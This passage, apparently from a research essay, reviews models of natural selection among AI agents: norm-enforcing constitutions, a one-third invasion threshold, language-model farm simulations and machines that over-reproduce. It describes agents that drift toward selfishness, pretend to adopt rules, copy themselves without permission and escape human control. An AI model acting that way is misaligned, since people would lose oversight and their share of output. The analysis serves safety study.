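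No agent chose to do worse work. The researchers never told the agents how the market paid them, and the agents had no memory or feedback. In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. The reworded prompts therefore do not explain the collapse.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not study enforcement, but checking another agent's work also uses tokens. A market that charges for tokens and pays nothing for checking could remove enforcers in the same way, even if no agent decided to leave the checking to others.

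### An economy of farms

Chassang (2026) asks in *Interactive Alignment* whether agents under this kind of selection could still keep one another generous to people. In the model economy, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. Before trading, each can read the other's constitution and refuse to trade. Afterward, each decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion.

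Some farms die in each round, and new ones go to the surviving agents in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the constitution of the agent that won it. People write the constitutions at the start and have no power after that.

Selection works against sharing because giving beer to people leaves an agent with less to invest in winning new farms. An altruist that sends half its beer to people invests only half as much as a selfish agent that trades equally often. Without enforcement, the altruists die out.

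### Rules that unravel from the top

Agents could defend sharing with a chain of rules:

1. Send half of your beer to people.
2. Trade only with agents that follow rule 1.
3. Trade only with agents that follow rule 2.

Nobody checks rule 3. An agent that stops following it loses no partners and may gain some, since it can now trade with agents that ignore rule 2. It does at least as well as its neighbours, so selection never removes it. If agents like this become common enough, nobody checks rule 2, and agents can drop that as well. Then nobody checks rule 1, and an agent that stops sharing grows faster. Adding a fourth rule to enforce rule 3 would leave the same problem, because nobody would check the fourth rule.

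Chassang proves that no chain of finite length is evolutionarily stable while people still receive something. An all-selfish population is stable, so a population that reaches that state tends to stay there. The proof does not show how fast the collapse happens. While everyone still obeys rule 2, agents that drop rule 3 gain no advantage and become common only by chance.

Agents can enforce the duty to enforce with a rule that applies to itself. Suppose each agent trades only with partners whose constitutions are at least as demanding as its own, including this rule. If an agent weakens any part of its constitution, even the part about choosing partners, it no longer meets the standard and its partners stop trading with it. Chassang calls agents with such a constitution "norm enforcers". A few mutants with weaker constitutions can trade only with one another, so they produce almost nothing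 and disappear.

The self-enforcing rule also works without generosity. Agents that share nothing and refuse to trade with anyone different from themselves form a stable population for the same reason generous agents do, and a cartel could use the same rule to protect itself.

### The one-third threshold

The defence works only against small invasions. Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to people, and u the share of agents that are selfish. Norm enforcers refuse to trade with selfish agents, so each kind trades only with its own. A norm enforcer then invests (1 − s)(1 − u) on average, and a selfish agent invests u. The two are equal when

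u = (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If norm enforcers send half their beer to people, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

| Selfish agents | Average investment of a norm enforcer | Average investment of a selfish agent | Which kind grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | Norm enforcers |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Norm enforcers |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 | Norm enforcers |
| 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Neither |
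| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | Selfish agents |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | Selfish agents |

When selfish agents make up between one third and one half of the population, they find fewer partners than norm enforcers do but grow faster because they invest all their beer. More generous norm enforcers are easier to displace. The share at which selfish agents start to grow faster falls to about 9% if the enforcers send 90% of their beer to people, and rises to about 47% if they send only 10%.

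### The long run

In a finite population that keeps mutating, chance will eventually push the share of selfish agents above the threshold. Chance can also bring an entirely selfish population back below it, so the long-run outcome depends on which crossing is more likely.

Chassang considers N agents, of which k are selfish, and replaces one at a time. The chance that the number of selfish agents falls by one, divided by the chance that it rises by one, is

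(1 − s)(N − k)/k

Combining these ratios over every step from 1 to N − 1 gives the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the whole population. For a selfish mutant among norm enforcers, it is

1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

For a norm enforcer among selfish agents, it is

[(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1)

If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists almost always of a single kind. The time it spends as each kind is proportional to that kind's chance of taking over. The long-run share of norm enforcers is therefore

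(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

With ten agents and s at 0.5, a selfish mutant has about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over, and a norm enforcer has a 1 in 19,683 chance. The second chance is 512 times smaller, so norm enforcers make up about 0.2% of the population in the long run. Their share rises to 7% if they send only a quarter of their beer to people, to 28% if they send a tenth, and to 50% only if they send none.

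The formula gives the proportion of time that norm enforcers prevail, but not how long they last before their first defeat. In a population of 100 norm enforcers that send half their beer to people, a single selfish mutant has about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over. Such a population could last longer than necessary if mutants arrived one at a time, so the greater danger is that many agents change at once.

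### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they still share and refuse to trade with most potential partners. Chassang therefore designs *pragmatic* norm enforcers, which do neither until they are numerous enough. When they make up less than half the population, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, so they grow as fast as selfish agents. Above one threshold they trade only with their own kind, and above a higher one they begin to share. Like people who gang up on a free-rider, they take on the burden of enforcement only when it is likely to work.

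If pragmatic agents start sharing late enough, the population spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state in the long run. With s at 0.5, that means waiting until they are at least two thirds of the population. The share of time can be much higher than half. In a population of ten, if the pragmatic agents start to exclude others when they reach 50% of the population, start to share at 85% and send half their beer to people at 95%, it is about 99%. The same method gave a figure of 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

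This resilience leaves people with nothing until 85% of the agents are pragmatic. Each agent must also correctly judge how many others share its rules, because an agent that underestimates the number has permission to keep everything.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the economy with 100 farms that made their decisions through OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model. He tested four constitutions in ten runs each. Every run started with identical farms and lasted 100 rounds.

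- **Altruists** returned at least half of their beer to people and avoided rotten seeds.
- **Enforcers** also rejected any partner that did not commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also rejected partners that were not selective about their own partners, or did not require the same of them.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** applied all these restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the previous round. Otherwise, they accepted any partner that returned something. They also cut their own contribution from 50% to 30% when a partner made no commitment to share.

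In every round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. The constitution was also a farm's only memory, and it had ten slots for short principles. After each round, the model rewrote one randomly chosen slot in about a quarter of the constitutions, then revised every constitution based on the farm's recent results.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
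|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Every kind of enforcement left people better off than altruism alone, and pragmatic norm enforcers did best. Norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer to people than ordinary enforcers did (p = 0.059), but their refusals to trade cut production by 17%, so people received about the same amount (p = 0.86). Pragmatic norm enforcers rejected as many trades as norm enforcers but gave people 25% more, a borderline significant difference (p ≈ 0.05).

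Sharing declined under all four constitutions. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with one of the first three were sending about 6% of their beer to people. If the altruists had kept giving half of what they produced, people would have received about 8,500 units, almost twice what the pragmatic farms delivered.

The farms usually moved toward pure selfishness gradually. Their commitments to people grew weaker or more conditional, and notes about seeds and growth displaced them. Farms also kept rejecting many trades after most of the sharing that these refusals were supposed to support had stopped.

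The simulation used an unusually high rate of change to save computing time. A norm enforcer has three rules about sharing and trading. If the rewriting falls evenly on the ten slots, it changes one of those three in 7.5% of farms each round. After six rounds, 37% of farms would have had at least one of them changed if selection removed none. Not every altered farm is selfish, but these changes are far more frequent than the rare mutations that the long-run formula assumes. The speed of the decline is therefore weak evidence of how fast real agents would change.

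It is also unclear how much of the decline selection caused. When the model revised a constitution, it could see how much the farm had invested and how many new farms it had won, so the revisions themselves may have favoured growth. Pilgrim and colleagues could separate the effects of selection and revision because they had a version without selection, but Chassang reports no such comparison.

Pragmatic enforcement also had the advantage with other models. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the shares sent to people were 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%, in the order of the table. In single runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the pragmatic farms also had the highest shares, 40% and 42% under two methods of rewriting. Norm enforcers did better than ordinary enforcers under one method and worse under the other.

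### What the model takes for granted

Chassang's agents can read one another's constitutions. Some developers publish the principles behind their models, but Chassang notes that it is hard to check that an agent applies them to every decision. The enforcers in the simulation rejected partners based on their constitutions, not on how much beer they had returned. An agent that promised to return half but returned a tenth would have passed every check. Stated principles are the weakest evidence for detecting violations, and Chassang suggests that agents could base their refusals on observed choices instead.

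The model also depends on production staying decentralised. Refusing to trade is a severe sanction in the model because a farm without a partner makes no beer. If an outcast could make a fraction v of the normal amount alone, a lone selfish agent would invest v, while each norm enforcer around it invested 1 − s. At s = 0.5, the outcast would grow faster than the enforcers if v were more than one half. Chassang accepts that the scheme cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated. Heavy reliance on a few model providers would not necessarily concentrate production, since many separate agents can run on one company's model.

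Finally, the agents inherit their behaviour and do not respond to the threat of exclusion, so only selection can remove selfish ones. Real agents might adopt a rule to gain access to partners, which would make enforcement take less time and fewer resources, or they might only pretend to adopt it. Bad behaviour can also spread without agents being copied. Chassang points to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents picked up goals and methods from a shared message board. A population could cross the one-third threshold this way even if no agents died.

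### Why outsiders are harder to protect

Earlier answers to second-order free-riding rely on enforcement making the group more productive. In Frank's model of policing, all members end up better off, and in the account by Boyd and colleagues, groups with enforcers outcompete groups without them. But Chassang's agents enforce a rule that makes their own group poorer, because they cannot invest the beer that goes to people.

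Competition between groups then favors those that give people less. Two equally large groups of farms might both have perfect enforcement. One enforces a rule to send half of all beer to people. The other enforces fair dealing among its own farms and sends people nothing, so it invests twice as much. If new farms replace all the old ones in each generation, the second group outnumbers the first by 1,024 to 1 after ten generations.

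A group could protect people without putting itself at a disadvantage if people gave it something valuable in return, such as customers, electricity or computing power. To cancel the disadvantage in this example, the sharing group's farms would have to produce twice as much beer with that help as the other group's farms did without it. People could offer such help only while they still controlled something the agents needed.

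### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy that people control and find that even this control may not be enough. Firms use machines that produce both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine copies its own software into the machines it makes. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to people. Copying errors cause some machines to make slightly more than one.

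If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain over-reproduction without anyone volunteering to police it. Machines that over-reproduce sell for low prices, so firms give them less electricity, and they die out.

The result changes if buyers see only an imperfect signal of how many machines each one made. Let h be the number of copies a faulty machine makes, and a the largest possible error in the signal. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever the signal looks suspicious, the faulty line grows by a factor of at least

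h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. For values of h just above 1, the chance of a suspicious signal is much smaller than the gain from the extra copies. The faulty line therefore spreads.

Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 and its probability falls linearly from a peak at zero error to zero at the extremes. A machine that makes 1.05 copies looks suspicious 12.5% of the time, so its lineage shrinks by about 8% a generation. One that makes 1.01 copies looks suspicious only 0.5% of the time, so its lineage grows by about 0.5%. Once such machines are normal, ones that make slightly more copies can spread among them. Ely and Szentes prove that if the signal is at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

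The proof establishes where the economy ends up, but not how soon. In this example, the largest excess that can spread is about 2%. If the signal were ten times as accurate, the limit would be about 0.02%, and the fastest-growing faulty line would gain only about 0.005% a generation. Buyers could also average out much of the error by comparing many machines with the same origin, but in the model they judge each machine by a single signal. Better monitoring might therefore delay the outcome for a very long time, but would not prevent it.

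The simulated farms show how such tolerance can arise. Enforcers returned half their beer but accepted any partner that promised 40%. A farm that cut its contribution to 40% kept all its partners and invested 20% more than its neighbours.

### Who controls the copying

These models matter most if agents multiply according to their success and people do not interfere. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. Chassang's economy fits the ecosystem scenario, while companies today mostly act as breeders.

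Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that the difference is crucial. People can select AIs for obedience and against aggression, as they did with domestic animals, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI. They agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that people selecting complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or exploited security flaws to do so without permission.

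The Hungarian HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also contrasts AI development with domestication in its summary of *Evolvable AI*. Breeding made animals easier to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes them better at deceiving people. Any imperfect control over reproduction favours traits that help a system escape that control.

The experiments on self-copying show that some systems can reproduce without permission, but not that a population of them is already competing and evolving outside experiments. Boudry and Friederich are therefore probably right about the present. However, controlling copying does not guarantee good results. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every copy in their experiment and still bred agents that were wrong 90% of the time, because they had penalized the wrong thing.

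Breeders can remedy second-order free-riding by rewarding enforcement directly, which agents in an open ecosystem cannot do. In the four-player game, a payment of 1 token for each justified sanction would cancel the enforcers' disadvantage, and a larger payment would make them multiply. Someone would have to check which sanctions were justified, or the payments would breed agents that punish the innocent.

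In Chassang's model, norm enforcers that send half their beer to people outgrow selfish agents as long as the selfish ones make up less than a third of the population. Breeders would only have to find and replace enough selfish agents to stay under that limit, and could leave the rest to mutual policing. But if new selfish agents kept appearing as fast as they did in the simulation, breeders might have to intervene in almost every round.
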